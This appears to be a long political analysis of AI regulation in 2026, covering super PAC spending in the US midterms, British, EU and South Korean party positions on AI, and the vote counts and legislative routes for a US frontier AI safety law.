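The most expensive fight over AI was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. Bores, a state Assembly member, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. Sataua reported that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge's analysis of the filings gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher.

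The result was at most a limited victory for the industry. Leading the Future had removed the RAISE Act's best-known author from the race, but the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), and he too campaigned on AI safety.

The attacks probably did not decide the outcome either. Bores's allies spent well over 50% more than Leading the Future, and other groups supplied close to half of the more than $40 million in outside money. Curi found that both networks' television and digital advertisements in 2026 mostly avoided AI. The primary was therefore a poor test of voters' views on the RAISE Act. Bot Mutiny quoted Bores as saying the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

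On the Republican side, Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after defying the White House over Utah's HB 286 and criticizing AI super PACs during his campaign. This shows that a Republican could publicly oppose Trump's White House on AI safety and still win, but one state race can't show that the issue is popular with Republican voters.

### "Data Center Darline"

The industry's largest loss in a general election was in South Carolina. Darline Graham, a Republican, had taken over her late brother Lindsey Graham's Senate seat in July and said in an August debate, "We need to build data centers." By Sataua's count, American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that favors data centers, spent $4.8 million on her in the primary runoff and general election. White puts the total at nearly $4.1 million.

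Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used that support against her, calling Graham "Data Center Darline" and setting up a website under that name. A group allied with Andrews ran an advertisement saying that data centers were paying for Graham's campaign to avoid regulation. Andrews won by 51.1 percent to 46.7 percent.

The money evidently gave Andrews a good line of attack, but it probably wasn't the only reason Graham lost. Trump had carried South Carolina by about 18 points in 2024. Democrats also won a Senate seat in Kansas, which Trump had carried by about 16 points and where the AI committees had spent only $81,000. Conservative states were moving toward the Democrats for reasons much larger than AI money.

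By then the networks had become cautious. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

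### What each side made of the results

Leading the Future's strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News in April that the network's "recent success" in primaries had allowed it to expand. The network said less about Bores's defeat, and a critic told Axios that its silence showed it knew it had not been responsible. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

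Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, drew a similar conclusion about the Senate in Kleinman's *The pro-human movement is winning* (2026). Both groups have an interest in describing the results this way, and Public First had itself backed Republicans who lost.

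Some winners had campaigned on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, who wants a ban on superintelligence and a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI, beat Rogers in Michigan. Manny Rutinel, who sponsored a broad Colorado AI bill, unseated a House Republican.

### Whether AI decided the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. By the next morning, the Associated Press had counted at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts that changed hands, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). Seven gains would give Democrats and their independent allies 54 senators. That morning, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 of the 435 House members.

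Time magazine's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centers helped Democrats win. Campaign advertising is one piece of evidence. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races with ads about AI or holding technology companies to account, which cost an estimated $60 million. It found only two ads that mentioned "Big Tech" from 2020 to 2024. The group, which campaigns against the large companies, points out that candidates test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them.

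That is good evidence that strategists thought the subject would help. But $60 million comes to about $440,000 per race, a small part of what a close Senate campaign costs. An advertisement that tests well may also change few votes. The most common themes were the cost of living and corruption, and data centers served as an example.

Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Stan reported. These results are strong evidence of anger at data centers, at least in the places that held votes. They don't show how the same people voted for Congress, and some who opposed a data center may have voted Republican.

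Democrats would probably have gained seats even if AI had not been an issue, which is the main reason to doubt that it decided the election. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since the Second World War except 1998 and 2002. Democrats gained about 40 House seats in 2018, during Trump's first term, when hardly anyone was campaigning on AI.

Another reason to doubt that AI was decisive is that two Republicans, Rogers and Husted, lost even though they had moved closer to voters by becoming more critical of data centers. They may have changed their positions too late for voters to believe them, though, and either might have lost by more without the change.

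In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Hiscott and Hendrycks note that more voters said the same of issues including government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Voters can call any number of issues a major factor, but when The Argument's survey let voters name only two, few chose AI. Hashim concludes that AI did not decide votes except in certain local races and ballot measures, and the evidence mostly supports him.

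Researchers could get better evidence by matching counties where a company had proposed a data center with similar counties where none had, and measuring how far each group moved toward the Democrats after 2024. If, hypothetically, the Democrats' margin improved by 12 points in the first group and 10 in the second, the proposals would account for about two points. That could decide a very close House race, but not the South Carolina race, which Andrews won by more than four points. Surveys that followed the same voters through the year could show whether people changed their minds about a candidate after learning the candidate's view of data centers. Campaigns could also test an advertisement by showing it to randomly chosen voters and withholding it from others.

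Electricity prices would still be hard to classify as an AI issue or a cost-of-living issue, because a voter who blames a data center for a higher bill is angry about both. That voter may have no opinion on frontier models, so even proof that data centers changed votes would be weak evidence of a mandate for laws on catastrophic AI risk.

### Changing positions without changing winners

Campaign money can also influence lawmakers without defeating them. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), AI executives are betting that their spending will influence the bills Congress is writing. A lawmaker who saw $8.1 million spent against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill. Leading the Future would then benefit without spending anything in that lawmaker's district, and a count of election wins and losses would not include this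 effect. The $20 million it has left is still useful because lawmakers may fear it will be spent against them.

The threat of campaign spending works only if lawmakers believe it. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for ending Senator Sherrod Brown's career in Ohio, and the head of Coinbase, one of its main donors, said that opposing cryptocurrency was a good way to end a political career. Brown won again in 2026 despite $64 million in spending by the crypto industry. White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake, and the AI network that copied it has a weaker record than Fairshake in close races. Public First has also shown that it will spend heavily to defend a candidate under attack.

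Supporters of regulation also use money to shape positions. In February, Public First Action sent candidates a questionnaire on transparency, whistleblower protections and how to divide authority between Congress and the states, Axios reported. Candidates who hope for the group's help have a reason to give the answers it wants, and may find it awkward to vote differently later.

It is hard to prove that campaign spending has changed any lawmaker's mind, because committees look for candidates who already agree with them. Groups that Rouhandeh classes as skeptical of AI spent more than $1 million supporting Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who opposes any federal override of state AI laws, but she may hold that position regardless of the money.

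A fairer test would compare lawmakers seeking reelection with those who are retiring and won't face another campaign. If only the first group dropped its support for safety bills after the attacks on Bores, money would be a likely cause. Researchers would need recorded votes to compare the groups well, but Congress has held almost none on frontier models.

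## Parties in Britain, the European Union and elsewhere

Only the United States has super PACs and the Senate's 60-vote rule, so other democracies can help show how much of the deadlock over AI comes from party disagreement. In several of them, the right leans somewhat toward light rules and the left toward strict ones, as in America. But the difference is smaller, and governments often act against these leanings.

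### Labour's promise

Before the British election of July 2024, the center-left Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models." Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech* reports that Peter Kyle, who later became technology secretary, said in February 2024 that Labour would legally require AI companies to share test data.

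Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons. A government with that majority can pass almost any bill, because its MPs seldom defy the leadership on important votes and the House of Lords can usually only delay a bill. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek suitable legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it named no bill. In November 2025 it still could not confirm when one might come, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

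Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, is openly worried about losing control of AI. On November 30 he told a committee of MPs that AI that can improve itself without human involvement seemed to have come much closer in recent months. He read from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. Its scientists were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

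The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles proposed by Burnham: people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and AI must serve good ends. He wants other countries to agree to them as a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The second and third principles resemble duties in the American FRONTIER Act, but a compact would not bind companies until governments wrote it into law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before any dedicated British AI law.

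MPs from three parties had asked for more than Burnham's principles include. On November 18, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, published a list of ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. Like those principles, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) covers independent verification and incident reports, but it adds a power to stop a dangerous model.

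### Whether Britain could legislate alone

Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, explained the government's reluctance on December 6. He said Britain might lose access to frontier models if it legally required independent testing before their release, and that no single country could pass such a law, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

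Developers are more likely to delay models in Britain than to withhold them permanently, though the fear of losing access is reasonable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $48 billion a year, $2 billion of it in Britain. Delaying a new model worldwide for a month to satisfy British testers might cost it as much as $4 billion, so it would rather give up the British market for a year. But it would probably release the model on time elsewhere and a month later in Britain, which would cost it at most about $170 million. British companies and defenders would then get each model late, while attackers abroad already had it.

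Companies have also delayed or withheld AI products in the European Union, which has stricter technology laws. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about six months after their American release. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold some of its models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

Reynolds's claim that no country could legislate alone is weaker, because California and South Korea have both done so, though neither requires a government test before release. He also warned against writing rules when there was nobody to regulate, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can set the terms for any AI sold in Britain.

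Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has given a different reason for having no bill. He said in the autumn that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model in Britain. A lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought he was overstating the law. Copyright owners can sue a developer for copying their work without permission, but the law doesn't forbid training itself, and a developer can buy licences. British copyright law also doesn't apply to a model trained in Texas, which could be just as dangerous to Britain.

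The government does want some new powers. In October it said it would consider how a cybersecurity bill could protect hospitals and utilities from AI that escapes human oversight, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Later that month, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the government had added a clause that would give it broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If Parliament passed the clause, ministers would have much of the power that Reynolds thinks it unwise to make into a general duty. They could use it when they chose, as the Trump administration used export controls in June.

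### The other British parties

The Conservatives, the main party of the center-right, took up catastrophic risk from AI before Labour did. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, warned that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely. He held the first international summit on AI safety a week later and founded what is now the AI Security Institute, but he didn't propose a law. The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, a guide to the 2024 manifestos, recommended the Conservatives to readers who wanted "more unfettered innovation".

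Kemi Badenoch, who has led the Conservative Party since November 2024, sounds more like the Republicans who want few rules. In July 2026 she warned against regulating so much that AI companies "don't even come here in the first place" and said of the technology, "The cat's out of the bag. We can't control it." Koopman (2026) reported in *Kemi Badenoch* that she also discussed energy prices and capital markets.

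Conservatives in the House of Lords have been bolder. Lord Fairfax called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" in January 2026, and in June Lord Holmes opened a debate on the case for a general AI bill, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes debates. Members of the Lords do not stand for election, so their speeches are weak evidence of what a Conservative government would do.

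The Liberal Democrats, a centrist party, promised in 2024 to work toward a common framework for AI across the economy. According to Autonomy's *Manifesto Review*, they also proposed citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public would help decide how the state uses algorithms. The party wrote mostly about privacy, bias and accountability. The Greens called for a precautionary approach and international coordination on AI's future risks, but their more specific promises concerned artists' rights and work.

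Reform UK, the populist party led by Nigel Farage, did not mention AI in its 2024 manifesto, according to the Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*. Its clearest position on technology is its 2025 promise to repeal the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect users from illegal and harmful material. This position on speech resembles American conservatives' complaint about censorship, but it does not show what Reform would require of frontier AI developers.

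The best evidence on the Scottish National Party (SNP), which wants Scotland to be independent, is a cross-party letter its politicians signed. In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and more than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter asking Burnham to support it. They included Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and SNP politicians and 15 former ministers, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. The government refused, and bills like Sobel's, which an ordinary MP proposes in a short speech, almost never pass without its help.

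The letter shows that concern exists in every major party except perhaps Reform, but only about one in twenty members of Parliament signed it, so it does not show that any party as a whole is concerned. ControlAI, the campaign group that published the letter, had also supported a Labour peer's debate in January on an international moratorium. The group's skill at lobbying may partly explain the range of signatures.

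Plaid Cymru, which campaigns for Welsh independence, is the party that comes closest to naming existential risk. Its MP Ben Lake led a Commons debate on November 19 to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems. He cited an engineer's warning that superintelligence could be an existential threat within this decade and said he was proud that Plaid Cymru was "at the forefront of this vital conversation" (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

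On AI and copyright, the British parties have voted the opposite way from what the American pattern would predict. In May 2025 the House of Lords voted 272 to 125 to make AI companies disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Conservatives and Liberal Democrats supported the requirement, and the Labour government used its Commons majority to remove it. Labour wanted AI investment, while the Conservatives, in opposition, could support musicians and authors at little political risk.

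NatCen, a British research institute, found that people with right-wing views were more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh their concerns about it, though the difference varied with what the AI was used for. Yet Labour voters use AI the most, according to City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. Americans who use AI like it more than those who don't. If the same is true in Britain, Labour voters' greater use of AI would narrow the difference between the parties' supporters.

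### The AI Act and its delay

Voters in the EU's 27 countries elect the European Parliament by proportional representation, so parties win seats roughly in line with their votes, and no party comes near a majority. Members sit in groups of similar national parties. The largest groups are the center-right European People's Party (EPP) and the center-left Socialists and Democrats.

On March 13, 2024, the European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The EPP, the Socialists and Democrats, the liberal group Renew Europe and the Greens together held about 490 seats, so even if all their members voted yes, more than 30 yes votes must have come from the nationalist right, the far left or members without a group. Not all opponents wanted fewer rules. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, opposed the act because he thought it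 allowed too much facial recognition.

Most of the EU's AI Act concerns uses of AI that could harm people's safety or rights, such as sorting job applications. A smaller part covers frontier models. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bills, must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under an official code of practice, these risks include loss of control and help with biological or nuclear weapons. The duties have applied since August 2025, and a year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue.

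Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission, belongs to the EPP. In September 2023 she quoted to the European Parliament a warning by researchers that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." By November 2025 her main concern was Europe's competitiveness, and the Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk uses of AI, which were due to apply from August 2026.

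The European Parliament voted on March 26, 2026, to delay parts of the AI Act, by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Most of the delayed rules would apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Members also wanted a ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people. The Socialists and Democrats, who had helped pass the act, have about 136 seats, twice the number of members who voted no or abstained, so most of the group voted for the delay unless a great many were absent.

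No large group therefore switched sides. The center-left accepted the delay to the AI Act and got something in return, while the EPP changed its emphasis most. The EPP could also have turned to the groups to its right, with which it has a majority. It had done so in November 2025 to cut companies' sustainability reporting duties, by 382 votes to 249, but it did not need that majority to delay the AI Act.

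### Resentment of American technology companies

European anger at American technology companies did not stop the delay. Left-wing members objected that the Commission was giving in to those companies and to Trump, who had threatened tariffs over European technology rules. But European companies wanted a delay too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

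The European Parliament postponed the rules on high-risk uses, which apply to thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers, but not the duties on frontier models, which apply mostly to American developers. Resentment of American companies could explain the difference, but so could timing, because the frontier duties were already in force and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed the code of practice.

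Many nationalist parties want Europe to depend less on foreign technology, but they also see Trump and Elon Musk as allies against what they call censorship by the EU. Musk promoted the far-right Alternative for Germany before the German election of 2025 and interviewed its leader on X, his social network. When the European Commission fined X €120 million that December, politicians on the nationalist right defended the company.

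### South Korea's nearly unanimous vote

South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law on December 26, 2024, by 260 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions. The conservative People Power Party held 108 of the 300 seats and the other members held 192, so at least 68 conservatives voted for the law. Relations between the parties were poor at the time. Three weeks earlier, the conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had declared martial law, and the Assembly had since impeached him.

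South Korea's AI Basic Act combined 19 separate bills and took effect in January 2026. It funds research and data centers as well as regulating AI, which made it easy for both main parties to support. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents. Lawmakers defined high-impact AI by its effects on life, safety and basic rights, and did not mention extinction. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

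So the vote shows that conservatives will support AI rules that come with subsidies and cost companies little, but not whether they would vote for a power to block a model's release. South Korea's liberals are not more cautious about AI than its conservatives. Lee Jae-myung, the liberal who won the presidency in June 2025, campaigned on a plan to invest 100 trillion won in AI and make the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

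### Electoral systems, discipline and home-grown companies

Proportional representation makes compromise necessary in the European Parliament, and a law that several groups have written together is harder for any one of them to repeal. That may be why members postponed parts of the AI Act rather than scrapping them, as some of its critics wanted. But parties can also agree without a mainly proportional system, as they have in South Korea, which fills most of its legislative seats in single-member districts, much as Britain and the United States do.

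Having a national AI company to protect can influence a government's position more than whether it is on the left or the right. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the general-purpose models behind chatbots and proposed self-regulation by developers. A centrist led France, a social democrat led Germany and a nationalist led Italy. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, two young companies that hoped to compete with American companies. The European Parliament insisted on binding rules and largely got them.

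A country without such companies has less to lose from strict rules, but it also has less power over the developers. As in Britain, a government that depends on foreign models can be as cautious about regulation as one that wants to protect its own. Canada's center-left Liberals also retreated. Their AI bill lapsed in January 2025, and the AI minister they appointed that year said he would put less emphasis on regulation.

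Comparing party manifestos across more countries is difficult because the Manifesto Project, whose researchers have coded manifestos from more than 50 countries, has no category for AI. The nearest category counts favorable mentions of technology and infrastructure. A promise to build data centers would fall under that category, while a promise to restrict frontier models would probably count as market regulation, which also covers consumer protection and rules against monopolies.

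Supporters of a law in Congress need to persuade lawmakers from both parties. In Britain, where party discipline is stronger, they mainly need to persuade the prime minister, who controls the parliamentary timetable and usually the votes of a majority. Burnham already says that AI may soon move beyond human control, and if he decided that a British law would help, he could probably get one passed within a year.

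## What party conflict means for laws on catastrophic risk

No American leader can pass a law as easily as Burnham could in Britain. From January 2027, any law on catastrophic risk will have to get past both a Democratic Congress and a Republican president.

### The votes a bill needs

Democrats and their independent allies will have 56 senators to the Republicans' 44, according to AFP's *Peltola Flips Alaska Senate Seat, Giving Democrats 56-44 Majority* (2026). In the House, Democrats had won 260 seats and Republicans 173 by December 4, as Commander (2026), in *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*, reported. The other two seats are in Louisiana, which holds runoffs on December 12 (Skinner (2026), in *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*). If every member votes and every Democrat supports a bill, it needs this many Republicans:

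| | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass the House** | 218 | 260–262 | 0 | 0% |
| **End debate in the Senate** | 60 | 56 | 4 | 9% |
| **Override a veto in the House** | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 | 16–17% |
| **Override a veto in the Senate** | 67 | 56 | 11 | 25% |

Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed. If six Democratic senators voted against a bill, its supporters would need 10 Republicans to end debate and 17 to override a veto.

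Four Republican senators (Hawley, Kennedy, Cruz and Thune) have already sponsored or negotiated bills on frontier AI. But they don't want the same bill, and none has promised to vote to override a veto. The hardest step in the table is finding seven more Republican senators who would.

Democrats are also unlikely to change the 60-vote rule. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who wanted to adjust how it works, challenged Chuck Schumer for the party leadership and lost (Stanton, 2026, *Chuck Schumer reveals Senate Democratic leadership team*). For AI bills, the rule matters less than the veto, because a bill that Trump would sign could probably get four Republican votes, and a bill he vetoed would need 67 Senate votes to override the veto even if the 60-vote rule changed.

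### The bargain and who would leave it

The deal that lawmakers discuss most would put federal safety duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, limit what states may require of them. *Democrats win Congress* (Rijo, 2026) concluded that the election result upended Republican plans to override state AI laws. Companies that want a single national rule must now offer Democrats something in return. Democrats also have less need for a deal, because the laws of California, New York and Illinois stay in force if Congress does nothing.

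No version of the bargain has come to a vote, so the likely opponents below are inferred from positions lawmakers have taken so far.

| Version | Democrats likely to leave | Republicans likely to leave |
|---|---|---|
| **Override of all state laws on AI development, with audits (June 2026 draft)** | Foushee and others who reject any override, and members close to the unions | Defenders of state authority |
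| **Narrower override, with licensed verifiers and emergency orders (July FRONTIER Act)** | Opponents of any override | Members who oppose new federal power over companies |
| **The same duties as a federal floor (Trahan's November revisions)** | Few, mostly those who find the duties too weak | Members whose main aim is one national standard, such as Cruz |
| **Government approval before release, with a narrow override** | Some moderates worried about innovation | Most of those who want few rules |

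Trump is more likely to sign a bill that broadly overrides state AI laws, but Democrats are more likely to keep supporting one that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further.

In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) compares an override to the North American trade agreement of 1993. The comparison also helps with counting votes. The House approved that agreement 234 to 200, with 132 Republican votes and only 102 Democratic ones, though a Democratic president had asked for it. An AI law could pass the Senate in a similar way, for example with 35 Republicans and 25 Democrats. But Schumer would have to bring a bill to the floor that most of his party opposed, which majority leaders seldom do.

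Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto threat creates an opening for light regulation. He is probably right that Trump is most likely to sign a modest bill. Democrats would still have to compare it with the state laws it replaced. If it required only disclosure and ended Illinois's independent audits, the largest developers would face weaker rules than before.

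### Who would write the rules

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, called in September for a bipartisan select committee on AI with subpoena power, Basu reported. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico made a similar call two weeks later (Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

John Hickenlooper took up the idea on November 19 in a letter to Schumer and Van Hollen, who were competing for the leadership. In the letter, which his Senate office (2026) published, he asks the next leader for a "day-one plan" to support outside evaluation of AI models and deal with cyber and biological dangers. He also wants the Senate to consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the work.

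Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint House-Senate committee. He also wanted to advance existing bipartisan bills and have the standing committees watch the industry more closely (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). His bills would have required independent evaluation of the leading companies and made developers liable for the risks they create. Because he was defeated, the proposed committee has no sponsor who controls the Senate's schedule.

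Senators who already control AI legislation have reason to resist a new committee. Maria Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee and has her own framework. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) describes the plan, which includes a role for federal testing. Cruz, the committee's departing chair, spent much of 2026 on a rival bill. A select committee that could write legislation would take work from both of them, while one limited to hearings would be less of a threat but would also achieve less. Opponents could also delay the resolution creating the committee, so its supporters might need 60 votes.

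House Democrats had this quarrel over climate change. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming and put Ed Markey, then a representative, in charge. John Dingell of Michigan, who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee and protected the car industry, said such panels were as useful as "feathers on a fish". The select committee could hold hearings but couldn't send bills to the floor. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came out of Energy and Commerce, after Henry Waxman of California had replaced Dingell as chairman. That change did more for the bill than creating the select committee had. Republicans closed the select committee when they won the House.

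Public hearings still have some value of their own because they produce testimony that people can later hold a company to, although private meetings let senators admit what they don't understand. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) blame Schumer for conducting much of the Senate's work on AI in private in 2023. They objected to his off-the-record meetings at the time.

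### Ways around a veto

The annual defense bill is the most promising route. Lawmakers in both parties want it to pass, and it was the only bill on which Congress overrode a Trump veto in his first term. He vetoed it in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms. The House overrode him 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13. He was then three weeks from leaving office, so Republicans risked less by opposing him than they would in 2027.

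A safety measure in the defense bill would still have to get past the negotiators, who drop provisions that endanger the rest of the bill. In 2025 they left out the ban on state AI laws. Senior Republicans supported the chip controls that reached the bill in December 2026, but a broad safety law doesn't yet have that support.

Congress can also attach conditions to government spending. It could bar the Commerce Department from spending money on its list of "onerous" state AI laws, or let agencies buy frontier models only from developers that accept independent audits. Trump would have to sign the spending bill or let agencies close. In May 2007 a Democratic Congress sent President George W. Bush a war funding bill that included a timetable for leaving Iraq and a higher minimum wage. He vetoed it over the timetable, then signed a version that dropped the timetable but kept the wage increase.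 A president will often accept an addition he dislikes unless it concerns an issue he considers central, and Trump has called the case for AI safety laws a hoax.

The president can still veto budget bills that are exempt from the Senate's 60-vote rule, and a requirement to test AI models before release would probably not qualify for inclusion in such a bill.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature. Franzen notes that the new majority can investigate the administration and block its nominees. Democrats could, for instance, refuse to confirm a commerce secretary who would not commit to testing frontier models. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more congressional oversight and advises companies to check how they keep documents before the inquiries begin.

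Investigations can establish facts quickly, but legislation may take much longer. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco until 2009. States moved sooner, and in 1998 the companies settled with 46 of them, agreeing to limit advertising and make annual payments.

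State law may be the strongest of these routes for AI as well. Democrats can block any attempt in Congress to override state laws, and one large state's strict rules can affect the whole country. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue, though they think a federal standard is possible. However, states can't easily do work that depends on secret information about weapons, and the Justice Department can still challenge their laws.

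Courts can also restrain developers without a new statute. A state attorney general may sue a company for deceiving the public if it breaks a published safety promise. WilmerHale tells clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, which suggests that careful lawyers will allow fewer promises as the legal risk of making them grows. Judges can award damages or enforce existing duties, but they can't set up a testing program.

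### Whether AI safety should be one party's cause

In his letter, Hickenlooper presents AI safety as a way for Democrats to win trust. He names it as one of three priorities for a "two-year audition" before the presidential election, and says a select committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". Obama gave similar advice in September. Other supporters of regulation want to avoid tying AI safety to one party, which is partly why the Public First network spent money on candidates in both.

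Their fear comes from what happened with climate change. In 1997 about half of Democrats and half of Republicans told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. The scientific evidence had become stronger in those years, so ignorance of it can't easily explain why the parties moved apart.

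The sociologists Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins combined 74 surveys from 2002 to 2010 into a measure of Americans' concern about climate change. Politicians' statements and votes, along with the state of the economy, explained most of the changes in that concern. Extreme weather had no measurable effect, and scientific information had only a small one. Because the measure covers the public as a whole, it doesn't show how each party's voters reacted.

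Political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared news coverage of climate change with opinion polls. The coverage often carried messages from Democratic politicians, and Republican voters tended to become more skeptical of climate change after them. An experiment pointed to the same effect. On this evidence, a well-known Democrat can push Republicans away from a cause just by championing it.

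Democratic leadership is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2008, two years after the release of Al Gore's film on climate change, the Republican nominee for president, John McCain, still promised to limit greenhouse gases. A recession, campaigning by the oil and coal industries, and primary challenges from the right all followed or grew stronger soon afterward. AI also differs from climate change in a way that could help, because its largest developers are concentrated in Democratic California, whereas limits on emissions threatened jobs in many Republican states.

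Polarization could stop a bill without making it unpopular. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 70 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans supported review before release, an average of 66 percent if the parties were equal in size. Suppose that after a Democratic campaign for review, support rose to 85 percent among Democrats and fell to 40 percent among Republicans. The average would still be 62.5 percent, but a Republican senator who voted for the bill would be backing something most Republican voters didn't support. Even near-universal support could split by party. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails, but that figure can't show how they would react to a bill with a party's name on it.

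The argument for having a party own the issue is that Congress neglects issues that neither party owns. Voters in both parties have wanted AI rules for years, but Congress has not passed them. The political scientist Patrick Egan found in *Partisan Priorities* (2013) that parties in power spend more and pass more important laws on the issues they own. A party that has promised to act also has to explain itself if it does nothing.

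Children's health insurance shows how this can work under a president who opposes the bill. In 2007 Democrats voted to expand the federal program, and Bush vetoed the bill. The House voted 273 to 156 to override him, 13 votes short of the required two-thirds, with 44 Republicans in favor. Democrats kept campaigning on the issue and passed the expansion within weeks of taking the White House in 2009. Nine Republican senators voted for it, so the campaigning had not ended all Republican support. In 2027, 44 Republican votes would be more than enough to override a veto in the House.

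### How long such laws last

Laws passed by one party do not always die young, and laws with support from both parties do not always survive.

| Law | Senate vote | Support from both parties? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Medicare (1965)** | 70–24 | Yes, with 13 Republicans | Still in force |
| **Clean Air Act amendments (1970)** | 73–0 | Yes | Still in force, and stricter since 1990 |
| **Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act (1988)** | 86–11 | Yes | Congress repealed most of it in 1989 |
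| **Affordable Care Act (2010)** | 60–39 | No | Largely in force |
| **Clean energy tax credits (2022)** | 51–50 | No | Republicans ended or cut many of them in 2025 |

Medicare fits both arguments. Democrats campaigned for it for years, and many Republicans voted for it after the Democratic landslide of 1964 made its passage likely.

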